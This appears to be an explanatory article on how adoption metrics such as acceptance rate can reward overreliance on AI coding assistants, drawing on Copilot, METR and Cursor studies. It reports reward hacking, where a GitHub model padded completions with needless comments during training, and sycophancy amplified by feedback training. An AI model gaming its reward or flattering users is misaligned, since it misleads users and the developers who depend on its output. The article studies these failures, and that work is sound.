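# When adoption metrics reward overreliance on AI assistants

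## What adoption metrics count, and what overreliance is

AI assistants are programs that suggest or produce work for a person to use, such as the next lines of a computer program, a draft email, a possible diagnosis or an answer to a question. Many now run on large language models, which learn to generate text from very large amounts of it. The organisations that buy these assistants want to know whether they are worth the money, and the companies that build them want to know which version is better. Both rely heavily on adoption metrics, which measure how much people use an AI tool, how often they accept its output or return to it, and how highly they rate it.

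These numbers measure what people did with the output, not whether it was right. Accepting a wrong answer adds as much to the count as accepting a right one, so an organisation that pushes for a higher count may get more useful assistance, more unnoticed mistakes, or a product that has become better at pleasing its users.

| Metric | What it counts | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Usage | How many people use the tool, and how often | An office counts the staff who opened the assistant at least once this month |
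| Acceptance rate | The share of suggestions shown that the user accepts | A phone keyboard offers 100 words and the writer taps 30 of them |
| Persistence | The share of accepted output still in place after a set time | Of ten sentences a writer took from an assistant, seven are still in the letter when it goes out |
| Adherence | How closely a person's decisions match the system's recommendations | A driver takes the route the navigation app proposed on nine trips out of ten |
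| Retention | The share of users who come back within a day, week or month | Of 100 people who tried a recipe chatbot on Monday, 40 open it again within the week |
| Approval signal | A user's direct verdict on an answer | A student taps the thumbs-up under an explanation |

Where a system issues alerts or recommendations, its operators often count the override rate instead, the share that the user dismisses.

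Even the simplest of these counts depends on how "active" is defined. Microsoft's documentation for its Copilot office assistant defines an active user as any licensed user who tried a Copilot feature during the chosen period. Young (2026) objects in *Adoption Telemetry* that such a dashboard doesn't distinguish an employee who samples an assistant twice a week from one whose whole job has changed around it. Microsoft also has a stricter count, described in Collab365's *Microsoft measures Copilot use by weekly habit* (2026), which requires use on at least 12 of the previous 28 days. This count distinguishes habitual users from people who are only curious, but it doesn't measure how carefully anyone uses the assistant.

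Organisations still have sensible reasons for using these numbers. The software already logs every click, so they take little effort to collect. They are also available quickly. A programmer accepts or rejects a suggestion within seconds, while a bug in it may not surface for months, and a hospital may wait as long to learn whether a treatment worked. In LeadDev's *The rise – and looming fall – of acceptance rate* (2025), an article for software managers, Yonatan Arbel of the software company JFrog says the acceptance rate is easy to track and that early on "any signal is better than none". Laura Tacho of the measurement company DX makes a narrower case in the same article, arguing that if developers hardly ever accept a tool's suggestions, the tool may not be much use. That seems right, but a high rate is harder to interpret because it can have several explanations.

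### Reliance, overreliance and sycophancy

In research on AI-assisted decisions, reliance is a behavior. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines it as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, and treats the ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones as a separate quantity. Trust is an attitude, so a tired clerk may distrust a program and still follow its recommendations to get home on time.

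Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, or that the user would have done better to reject. Underreliance means rejecting output that is right and would have helped. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental studies, uses nearly the same definitions. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) also counts it as overreliance when a person hands a system a task they should have kept. Among its examples are lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations to nonexistent cases, supplied by a language model.

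Heavy use alone is therefore not overreliance. Someone who accepts the 95 correct suggestions out of 100 and rejects the five bad ones relies on the tool heavily and does so well. An employee who accepts a suggestion to please a manager and deletes it a minute later is not overrelying either, because they inflated the count without relying on the tool. Inflating the count, using a tool because it helps, and trusting it when it is wrong all raise an adoption metric.

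Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking it or using one's own judgement. It is one of several causes of overreliance. Ibrahim and colleagues also discuss lack of time, limited attention and interfaces that make advice effortless to accept.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It is a fault in the model's answers, whereas overreliance is a fault in the user's checking, so either can occur alone. A nurse may fail to check a wrong drug dose that a model gave in a neutral tone, and a novelist may recognise and ignore a model's empty praise for a weak chapter.

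Sycophancy and overreliance can also make each other worse. People have little reason to check an answer that confirms what they already thought, and Ibrahim and colleagues warn that agreeable answers can discourage critical evaluation in this way. Users who do not check answers will also approve of pleasant ones that are wrong, and if a developer trains the next model on that approval, the model learns to please. Ibrahim and colleagues cite work in which training on human feedback amplified sycophancy, and note that human raters often prefer confident-sounding answers whether or not they are correct.

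### What goes into an acceptance rate

A little arithmetic makes the difficulty exact. Let q be the share of suggestions that are right, a the share of right suggestions that users accept, and e the share of wrong suggestions that they accept. Then:

acceptance rate = q × a + (1 − q) × e

The product q × a is useful acceptance. The product (1 − q) × e is overreliance, and e alone measures how often the user's checking fails. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) write the sum of the two products as correct adherence plus wrong adherence.

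Suppose two teams use the same tool, and each sees 100 suggestions, of which 80 are right. Team A accepts 72 of the right ones and 6 of the 20 wrong ones, for an acceptance rate of 78%. Team B accepts 76 right and 18 wrong, for a rate of 94%. Team B accepts four more right suggestions than team A, but also twelve more wrong ones. If each suggestion answers a yes-or-no question, so that rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one, team A makes 86 correct decisions and team B makes 78. Accepting every suggestion would give 80, so team B does slightly worse than the tool alone. A manager who saw only the acceptance rates would probably still think team B was using the tool better.

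If team A gets a better tool, one that is right 95% of the time, and checks suggestions as carefully as before, the team's rate rises to 87%. The rate would also have reached 87% if the team had kept the old tool and checked less carefully, accepting 15 of the 20 wrong suggestions instead of 6.

| Case | Right suggestions (q) | Right ones accepted (a) | Wrong ones accepted (e) | Acceptance rate | Wrong suggestions accepted per 100 shown |
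|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 80% | 90% | 30% | 78% | 6 |
| Team B | 80% | 95% | 90% | 94% | 18 |
| Team A with a better tool | 95% | 90% | 30% | 87% | 1.5 |
| Team A with the old tool and laxer checking | 80% | 90% | 75% | 87% | 15 |

The rate is 87% in both cases, so it doesn't show that ten times as many mistakes get through in one as in the other.

Even if we know how accurate a tool is and how often a person follows it, the accuracy of the person's final decisions can still vary widely. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of a tool that makes the right yes-or-no recommendation 70% of the time and a person who follows 70% of its recommendations. The person's final accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%. It is 100% if the person follows every right recommendation and no wrong ones, and 40% if they follow every wrong one and reject almost half of the right ones.

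For some researchers, reliance may count as excessive when the acceptance rate is higher than the system's accuracy. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists this shortcut among several criteria. Anyone who accepts 94 suggestions when only 80 are right must have accepted at least 14 wrong ones. But an acceptance rate below the system's accuracy can also include wrong suggestions, and team A's 78% includes six.

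Experiments suggest that the gap between a and e can be small. In one condition of *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two leading answers to questions from a low-confidence subset. They adopted the model's suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong. The size of this gap determines how much a better tool raises the acceptance rate. If a tool is right ten percentage points more often, the rate rises by six points with team A's habits but by only 1.6 points with those in the experiment, a change that ordinary week-to-week variation could easily hide. Where people cannot tell good suggestions from bad, the acceptance rate mostly measures how willing they are to accept suggestions. It is uncertain how well such figures apply to trained staff, since 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed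 recruited novices.

A high acceptance rate isn't necessarily bad. Suppose a tool is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, and someone who cannot judge its suggestions accepts half of them at random. That person will be right half the time. If they accepted every suggestion, they would be right 80% of the time, though their judgement would be no better. Schoeffer and colleagues point out this effect, and it is a fair argument for encouraging adoption where the tool is plainly better than its users, but a poor one for relying on those users to catch the tool's mistakes.

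The formula has two problems. First, an acceptance does not always mean that the AI changed anything, because the user may have been about to write the same line. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) therefore examines only cases in which the user's first answer differed from the AI's. Second, q depends on each suggestion being either right or wrong. This works fairly well for a line of code or a yes-or-no diagnosis, but a long answer may have correct facts and faulty logic, and advice about whether to leave a job cannot be checked against a correct answer. Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging such cases by what happened to the user afterwards, which is sensible but loses the speed and low cost that made the metrics attractive.

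### Four uses of a metric, in order of pressure

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, warned that a regularity in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's law is now more familiar in the wording "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) points out that the regularity may have been real but depended on conditions that the pressure then changed. In the same way, acceptance may track usefulness quite well as long as nobody has a reason to care about it.

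*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) ties the importance of Goodhart effects to the amount of power that goes into improving the proxy, the measurable stand-in for the real goal. On that basis, the uses of an adoption metric fall into a rough order, from least to most pressure: reporting it, setting it as a target for staff, choosing between product versions by it, and training a model on it. The order has exceptions, since a quota that decides who keeps a job may well cause more distortion than a single product trial.

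When an organisation only reports a metric, people have little reason to change their behaviour, and the risk is that someone will misread the metric. Young proposes a scoring system for workplace adoption and concedes that it would give its best scores to a team that accepts AI work without checking it, since such a team completes many tasks, escalates few and overrides none. This follows from the scoring rules alone, and Young had no field data on how common such teams are.

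Once managers make the metric a target, staff have a reason to raise it. A quota may get hesitant people to try a tool that helps them, but some of the added use will be only for show. Arbel, in the LeadDev article, fears a "game of compliance" in which developers accept more suggestions to look productive. Collab365 similarly advises against making the 12-day usage score a target in isolation.

Economists have another reason to expect trouble, even when no one is dishonest. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model a worker who divides attention among several tasks for an employer who can measure some of them better than others. In the main version, the burden on the worker depends only on the total attention spent, so a bigger reward for one task draws attention away from the rest. Their examples are teachers who drill pupils for the test and neglect curiosity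 and writing, and factory workers paid by the piece who make more goods of lower quality. The case for rewarding any one task weakens as the competing tasks become harder to measure, and a flat wage can be the best contract even when a good measure of output exists.

The model fits AI assistants closely. Logs record when someone accepts a suggestion, but not how carefully they read it, and if careful reading leads them to reject it, the rejection counts against them. A bonus for acceptance would therefore reward team A for working like team B. Besides dropping the bonus, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest splitting the job so that different people do the easily measured tasks and the hard-to-measure ones. For an AI tool, that would mean giving the checking to someone whose pay does not depend on how much gets accepted.

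Companies that build assistants can also use the metric to choose between versions of the product, usually through an A/B test, which gives different versions to random groups of users and compares the results. The metric then affects what users see, even if they don't know it exists. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that illustrates what such a test might select. In it, 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI that combined a reading of the photographs with a reading of the specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, and others also saw the two separate readings. People followed the advice more often when they could see that the readings agreed, but seeing them disagree did not change their decisions. The AI was right 75% of the time in both cases. A company that chose the version whose advice people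 followed most often would have kept the more detailed display, even though its users would have been no better at catching errors.

If a metric equals the true goal plus some random error, repeatedly picking the highest scorer out of many candidates also tends to select ones whose scores are inflated by a large error. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart and hold that it affects every imperfect metric.

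Training a model on the metric applies the most pressure. In reinforcement learning, a developer uses some number as a reward signal, and training repeatedly adjusts the model to raise it. Raising the reward in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking. Training can also lead a model to produce outputs unlike any seen when acceptance and quality went together, and the old relationship may fail altogether for those outputs. Manheim and Garrabrant call this extremal Goodhart. If the reward is acceptance, the model gets the same reward for a wrong suggestion that the user fails to catch as for a right one that the user accepts. Training can therefore raise the acceptance rate by making more of the suggestions right, which raises q, or by making the wrong ones harder to recognise, which raises e even if users check as carefully as before.

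## GitHub Copilot: acceptance rate as a measure of productivity

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, offers a code completion tool called Copilot. When a programmer pauses while typing, Copilot shows a likely continuation in grey, from part of a line to several lines long. The programmer presses tab to accept it or keeps typing to reject it. Researchers had counted acceptances for earlier code completion tools, assuming that more accepted code meant more benefit. GitHub's researchers were the first, as far as they knew, to show a clear link between these counts and how productive programmers feel.

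For *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues emailed a survey to 17,420 people using Copilot in its free technical preview. They could match 2,047 responses to about four weeks of usage data. Respondents rated twelve statements on a five-point scale, including "I am more productive when using GitHub Copilot" and others about frustration, speed and code quality. The researchers averaged each person's ratings into one productivity score.

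The average respondent saw 1,872 suggestions and accepted 504 of them, or 27%. Ten minutes after acceptance, 241 of the 504 were unchanged, and 382 were at least mostly unchanged, meaning the programmer had changed less than a third of the text.

People who accepted a larger share of suggestions tended to report higher productivity. The correlation was 0.24, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Acceptance rate therefore accounts for about 6% (0.24 squared) of the variation in productivity scores. This relation is weak, but none of the other measures had a stronger one.

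| Measure | Correlation with reported productivity |
|---|---|
| Accepted, as a share of suggestions shown | 0.24 |
| Mostly intact after ten minutes, as a share of suggestions shown | 0.22 |
| Unchanged after ten minutes, as a share of suggestions shown | 0.17 |
| Characters accepted per hour of active use | 0.16 |
| Mostly intact after ten minutes, as a share of suggestions accepted | 0.04 |
| Unchanged after ten minutes, as a share of suggestions accepted | 0.00 |

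The researchers were surprised that persistence correlated so weakly. Their explanation, which is plausible, is that a suggestion can be useful as a template to rework, while a correct but obvious line saves only a few keystrokes. But the gap between persistence and acceptance was smaller than the bottom rows of the table make it look. When surviving suggestions are counted as a share of all suggestions shown, the correlation is 0.22, practically the same as for acceptance. On this evidence, GitHub could have used a survival-based rate from the start with almost no loss in correlation.

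In the survey, acceptance rate correlated with how productive respondents felt. The researchers did not time their work or examine their code, and all the respondents had volunteered for the preview and agreed to receive emails. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge these limits, citing a small experiment in which programmers liked Copilot but finished their tasks no faster with it. They also point out that a programmer who accidentally accepts 80% of suggestions because of a faulty tab key will probably not be more productive as a result. A correlation across people doesn't show that raising one person's acceptance rate would make that person more productive.

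The acceptance rate also varies for reasons unrelated to the tool. Among users in the United States, it averaged 21.2% during weekday working hours and 23.5% at weekends. The hour itself had very little effect. The rate depended more on who was coding, since people who mostly work office hours accept less, and on whether they were coding at a time that was usual for them. A company that compares two teams, or a normal month with a holiday month, could easily mistake such a difference for a change in quality.

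### Cutting a suggestion in two

In the same paper, Ziegler and colleagues warned that a company could raise the acceptance rate without helping anyone. Suppose Copilot shows four suggestions and the programmer accepts one, for a rate of 25%. Now suppose Copilot splits every suggestion in half and offers the second half only if the programmer accepts the first. The programmer accepts both halves of the good suggestion and rejects the first half of each of the other three, which makes two acceptances out of five, or 40%. The programmer ends up with the same code but has pressed tab twice instead of once.

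Smaller pieces inflate the rate further. If the share of whole suggestions that a user accepts is r, and the tool cuts each into k pieces, then:

new rate = k × r / (k × r + 1 − r)

Splitting each suggestion into five pieces raises the rate in the example from 25% to 62.5%. Splitting each into two would raise Copilot's rate from 27% to about 43%. Real users would sometimes accept the first half of a bad suggestion because that half is fine, which would push the rate higher.

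Here the product inflates the acceptance rate without any overreliance by the programmer, who judges each suggestion just as well as before. A team could cause this by accident if it keeps whichever version scores higher in A/B tests. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that they could not recommend the acceptance rate as the sole criterion of quality, but they thought it useful for comparing small changes to the same model, where the length and timing of suggestions stay roughly constant.

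### Accepting first and checking later

Programmers often accept a suggestion without having judged it good enough to use, although the formula in the previous section treats acceptance as that judgement. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) watched 21 programmers from their own organisation solve short coding tasks with Copilot. Immediately afterwards, the participants reviewed a recording of their session and labelled each segment with what they had been doing.

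In 61 of these stretches, programmers had accepted a suggestion without fully checking it and meant to check it afterwards. Some wanted to read it in the editor's usual colours instead of Copilot's grey. Others were getting a function one line at a time and couldn't judge a line until they had seen the lines that followed. Programmers later edited 53% of the suggestions they had planned to check after accepting, compared with 18% of those they had checked beforehand.

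The usage log does not capture most of the work of checking suggestions. Mozannar and colleagues found that when programmers accepted a suggestion and checked it later, they spent an average of 3.25 seconds on it before pressing tab, but 15.21 seconds once the later checking was included. Over whole sessions, participants spent 22.4% of their time thinking about and verifying suggestions, more than on any other activity, and 14% writing new code. Even so, 17 of the 21 participants agreed that Copilot had helped them finish faster. The study cannot show whether they were right, because nobody did the tasks without Copilot.

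In 53% of the deferred cases, the programmer checked the code immediately after accepting it. In the rest, the programmer did something else first and may never have gone back to check. Both kinds of case count equally toward the acceptance rate. Code that is accepted and then checked immediately inflates the rate without any overreliance, but when the programmer moves on first, a mistake may well stay in the program.

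Mozannar and colleagues recommend counting the suggestions that remain in the code after, say, ten minutes. This excludes suggestions that a programmer accepts, inspects and then deletes, so it corrects well for deferred checking. It corrects poorly for overreliance, because mistakes that the programmer never notices stay in the code and are counted along with correct code.

### When a suggestion is worth reading

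A rejected suggestion also has a cost, because the programmer may have spent time reading it. In a second paper, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, worked out how likely acceptance must be before a suggestion is worth showing at all. Let v be the time it takes to check the suggestion, l any time spent waiting for it, w the time to write the code by hand after rejecting it, and d the time to fix the suggestion up after accepting it. If the probability of acceptance is below the following threshold, showing the suggestion costs more time than it saves:

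p* = (v + l) / (w − d)

Suppose checking takes 6 seconds, there is no wait, writing the code takes 30 seconds and fixing the suggestion takes 10. The threshold is then 6/20, or 30%. With a 40% chance of acceptance, the programmer spends an average of 6 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 30 = 28 seconds, two fewer than without the suggestion. With a 20% chance, the average is 32 seconds, two more than without it.

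The formula counts only the programmer's time. If the programmer glances at each suggestion for 2 seconds instead of 6, the threshold drops to 10% and many more suggestions seem worth showing. The formula includes time lost to a bug only if the programmer finds the bug before finishing the task. Careless checking therefore makes the tool look more efficient, at least until someone has to fix the program.

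These times were very hard to estimate from usage logs. Mozannar and colleagues' best model explained only 13% of the variation in how long people take to check a suggestion. They instead predicted whether people would accept a suggestion, using the logs of 535 Copilot users at Microsoft, and then calculated what would have happened if Copilot had hidden the suggestions that looked likely to be rejected.

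In one setting their method hid 52.9% of suggestions, and users had rejected 91.3% of the hidden ones. At the test data's acceptance rate of 22.5%, users accept 225 of every 1,000 suggestions. Hiding 529 removes about 46 that they would have accepted, which leaves 179 acceptances out of 471, a rate of 38%. (The paper's own formula gives 45.6%, which the researchers expected to be an overestimate.) The rate rises by more than 15 points, though no suggestion has improved and users lose a fifth of the ones they would have accepted. They may still be better off, because they no longer have to deal with 483 suggestions they would have rejected. The acceptance rate doesn't show whether they are, and the researchers themselves cite Goodhart's law and call for a study with real users.

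They also tested what happens if predicted acceptance decides which suggestion to show. They took 164 small Python problems with known correct solutions, cut each solution off at every possible length, and used a model trained on the Microsoft logs to score how likely a user would be to accept each piece. Every piece was correct as far as it went, so the ideal choice was usually the complete solution. When the model's input was only the problem description, the top-scoring pieces varied widely in length. When the input also included at least the first line of the solution, the top-scoring piece fell within the first fifth of the available code for over 60 problems. For at least 40, it was a single token, the unit of text that a language model handles, often a word or part of one.

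As with the halved suggestions, the first line of a long suggestion is more likely to be right than the whole, so it is more likely to be accepted. Mozannar and colleagues caution that their model learned only from Copilot's own suggestions, which may already have been short. Their experiment only ranked prewritten pieces of code. Training a model directly on accept and reject decisions, as the makers of the code editor Cursor later did, gives the metric more influence over what the model writes.

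Acceptance also depends heavily on what the programmer is doing. Using the labelled recordings from the 21 programmers, the researchers could predict acceptance with 61.9% accuracy from the usage data alone, and with 83.6% accuracy when they added the programmer's activity at the time. Someone writing a comment, for example, may ignore a suggestion they would have accepted a minute later.

### Planting wrong suggestions

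Researchers can plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, in a tool's output to test whether the people who accept the most suggestions also miss the most mistakes. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel et al., 2026) uses seeded errors in Clover, a completion tool the researchers built to look and work like Copilot. Clover suggests one line at a time, and occasionally the line contradicts what the user is trying to do, for example by lowering a counter that should go up. The researchers call these lines attention checks, and a user who accepts one fails.

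The data came from 55 students in a first-year programming course at Temple University, who had an hour for a standard exercise and didn't know about the planted lines. Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions with the tab key tended to fail a larger share of the checks, with a rank correlation of 0.73, which is very strong for behavioural data. Those who looked at suggestions for longer tended to fail fewer checks, but that relation was much weaker, at −0.26.

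Some of the 0.73 comes from how the two rates are defined. When a student accepts a planted line with the tab key, it counts as both a tab-accept and a failed check, so the rates partly measure the same key presses. Still, the result fits the earlier evidence that people can accept wrong suggestions almost as readily as right ones. In a group like this one, a high acceptance rate seems a reasonable warning sign.

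However, students with higher tab-accept rates did not write measurably worse programs. The correlation between the tab-accept rate and the number of automatic tests a student's program passed was −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of 55. This may be partly because students saw which tests failed whenever they ran their code, so they had a second chance to find mistakes they had accepted. The scores also bunched at the extremes, with 22 students passing all 26 tests and others submitting programs that did not compile, and this makes any relation harder to detect. How much harm careless acceptance does will depend on what other checks the user has, and these beginners had a ready-made set of tests.

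### GitHub changes its metrics

GitHub later encountered the problem its researchers had described. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, a post about a new model for Copilot, the company had optimised the original product for the highest possible acceptance rate. It later realised that this could favour the wrong suggestions, "incorrectly favoring a high volume of simple and short suggestions". Users had complained that such suggestions were not what they needed.

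The company now also optimises for accepted-and-retained characters, the amount of suggested text that users accept and then keep. This measure is harder to inflate than the acceptance rate. Splitting a 100-character suggestion in two doesn't raise the count, because the halves still add up to 100 characters, and text that a user accepts and soon deletes isn't counted. However, characters accepted per hour had been one of the weaker correlates of felt productivity in the 2022 survey, at 0.16 against 0.24 for the acceptance rate.

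GitHub still measures how often users accept Copilot's suggestions, along with how often suggestions appear and how quickly. Before it uses these measures in an A/B test with users, GitHub runs the suggested code against tests, has a separate language model grade it for quality, relevance and helpfulness, and asks developers to compare models side by side in their own work.

During reinforcement learning, an early version of the new model learned to write longer completions and padded them with too many comments, the notes in a program that the computer ignores. GitHub describes this as reward hacking and responded by penalising unnecessary commentary. The post doesn't specify the reward that caused it, so it's unclear whether counting retained characters played any part. But a model could exploit that measure in the same way. A comment can't break a program, so a user has little reason to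 delete it, and every character of it counts as retained.

GitHub reports that the finished model raised accepted-and-retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. The two figures are more convincing together than alone, because splitting suggestions would have raised the acceptance rate without changing the number of retained characters, while padding them adds characters but gives users more reasons to reject them. Neither figure separates correct code from code with unnoticed errors. GitHub depends on its tests and human reviewers to do that.

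### Feeling faster and being faster

The 2022 survey compared acceptance rate with programmers' own sense of their productivity, so its value as evidence of actual productivity depends heavily on how accurate that sense is. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided for almost every task whether they could use AI tools. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude models.

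The developers had forecast that AI would cut their working time by 24%, and after the trial they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it. Outside experts were also wrong, as economists had predicted a 39% saving and machine-learning specialists 38%.

Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or changes submitted, and had found gains of 14% to 51%. Becker and colleagues point out that such counts can rise because AI writes wordier code or because developers break one change into several. Their own trial guarded against this kind of inflation, which GitHub's researchers had worried about, by fixing the list of tasks before the coin flip, so that the flip did not change the work to be done.

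They also caution against generalizing the finding. The projects were large and mature, with strict standards, and the developers knew them thoroughly, which left less for an assistant to add. Newcomers to a project might well have benefited from using one.

The trial does not refute the 2022 correlation either. If all programmers overestimate their gains by a similar amount, those who feel most productive may still be the most productive. But an organisation deciding whether to pay for a tool needs to know how much time it saves, and the experienced developers in the trial thought the tool saved them time when it actually slowed them down.

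Self-reported gains have grown since then. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) ran from February to April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR expected the speed figure to be higher, because people use AI for extra tasks that are quick to do but not very important. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect the published work of two, and concluded that both were overstating the gain.

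### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the results and gives reasons not to trust them.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
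| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, so the raw figures are compatible with either a speed-up or no effect. METR (2026) says AI was likely helping developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

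The main difficulty was that a growing number of developers refused to do half of their work without AI, even for pay. The trial offered $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first, which probably led more of them to refuse. Among those who joined, between 30% and 50% told the researchers that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. Another completed none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI.

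The trial compared work with AI against work without it, but the developers and tasks with the most to gain from AI had dropped out. METR therefore regards its estimates as a probable lower bound on the true benefit. That is a sensible reading, but it assumes that developers know roughly where AI helps them, and in the first trial they had badly misjudged its effect. Their refusal to work without AI is strong evidence of adoption and would count as a success under any retention metric, but it doesn't show whether the tools were saving them hours or had merely become a habit.

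Measuring how many hours a task took had also become harder, because some developers now used agents, AI systems that carry out a whole task by themselves, and did unrelated work while they waited.

METR considered several other designs, including shorter and better-paid experiments, and has since tried one of them, which gives everyone the same task. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, using one of two Claude models assigned at random. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design avoids the problem of refusals because nobody has to work without AI, but it only measures how much one model improves on another at one task, not how either compares with working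 unaided. By late 2026, METR had good reason to think that the 19% slowdown was out of date, but no reliable estimate of how much AI speeds up experienced developers on their own projects.

Data from companies suggest that some of the gain may be lost in code review, in which a colleague inspects a change before it goes into the product. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) followed software teams at 718 firms as they adopted AI coding assistants and, later, agents. Both raised coding productivity, but the firms' output of finished software rose by less. With agents, review was the bottleneck. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent a larger share of changes back for revision. Mozannar and colleagues saw individual programmers defer checking in a similar way, but here the checking falls to someone else. Counting accepted suggestions, or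 the tokens that some companies now track, leaves out the reviewer's time.

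## Cursor: training models on what users accept

GitHub used the acceptance rate to choose between versions of Copilot, and later added a measure of retained text. The makers of Cursor, a rival code editor, trained their models directly on users' decisions, using a press of the tab key as a reward signal. This optimizes for acceptance more strongly than A/B testing does.

Cursor developed these methods as an independent company. SpaceX later bought it for $60 billion, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. In *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, Bonifacic (2026) reported the editor's renaming to Grok Build on 30 November.

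### From a keypress to a new model

Cursor's completion tool, Tab, predicts a programmer's next action every time they type a character or move the cursor. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, put the volume at more than 400 million requests a day. They describe a training cycle with five steps:

1. Tab either shows a suggestion or shows nothing.
2. The editor logs whether the programmer accepted the suggestion.
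3. The training system turns that decision into a reward.
4. It adjusts the model so that well-rewarded actions become more likely and badly rewarded ones less likely.
5. Cursor sends the new version to users, whose decisions supply the data for the next round.

Deploying a version and collecting its data takes one and a half to two hours. Jackson and colleagues write that most other developers train on fixed datasets or the judgements of paid raters, and release a new model every few months.

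The fourth step uses a method known as policy gradient. If the model, in situation s, takes action a with probability π(a | s) and receives reward R, then the direction in which to adjust the model is:

direction of improvement = average of [ R × gradient of log π(a | s) ]

The gradient of log π(a | s) is the change to the model's internal numbers that would make that action more likely. A positive reward moves the model in that direction, a negative reward moves it in the opposite direction, and a larger reward moves it further. The average is only correct if the actions came from the current version of the model. Each update makes the existing data out of date, which is why Cursor needs to deploy new versions so quickly.

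Cursor's post doesn't specify what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open imitation that logs an acceptance when the user presses tab, and a rejection when the user makes some other edit or lets ten seconds pass. This rule can penalise a suggestion because the programmer spent more than ten seconds reading it carefully.

### Why 25% is the break-even point

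Jackson and colleagues explain the reward with a simplified example. Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only when the user is at least 25% likely to accept it. It can then assign a reward of 0.75 for an acceptance, −0.25 for a rejection and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing the suggestion earns on average:

expected reward = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

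The expected reward is positive only when p, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. For any other cutoff t, a reward of 1 − t for acceptance and −t for rejection gives an expected reward of p − t.

Because showing nothing always earns 0, the model also learns when to show no suggestion. This helps because the code written so far often doesn't reveal what the programmer will do next, so even a perfect model would have to guess. Copilot had handled this with a separate filter. According to a 2022 analysis that Jackson and colleagues cite, the filter used 11 inputs, including the programming language and the user's last decision, and blocked suggestions that scored below 15%. Cursor's team preferred to change the model itself so that it would not produce the poor suggestions.

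A 25% cutoff is reasonable for a programmer who spends 5 seconds checking a suggestion and saves 20 seconds by accepting it. But the cutoff can suppress good suggestions. If a suggestion is right 90% of the time but looks so unfamiliar that users accept it only 20% of the time, its average reward is −0.05, and the model learns to withhold it.

Cursor's actual reward also accounted for the size of the suggestion and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more. The reward needs to account for size because, under the simple rule, splitting suggestions in two can increase the total. In the earlier example of a programmer who accepts one suggestion out of four, halving every suggestion raises the total reward from 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0 to 2 × 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75.

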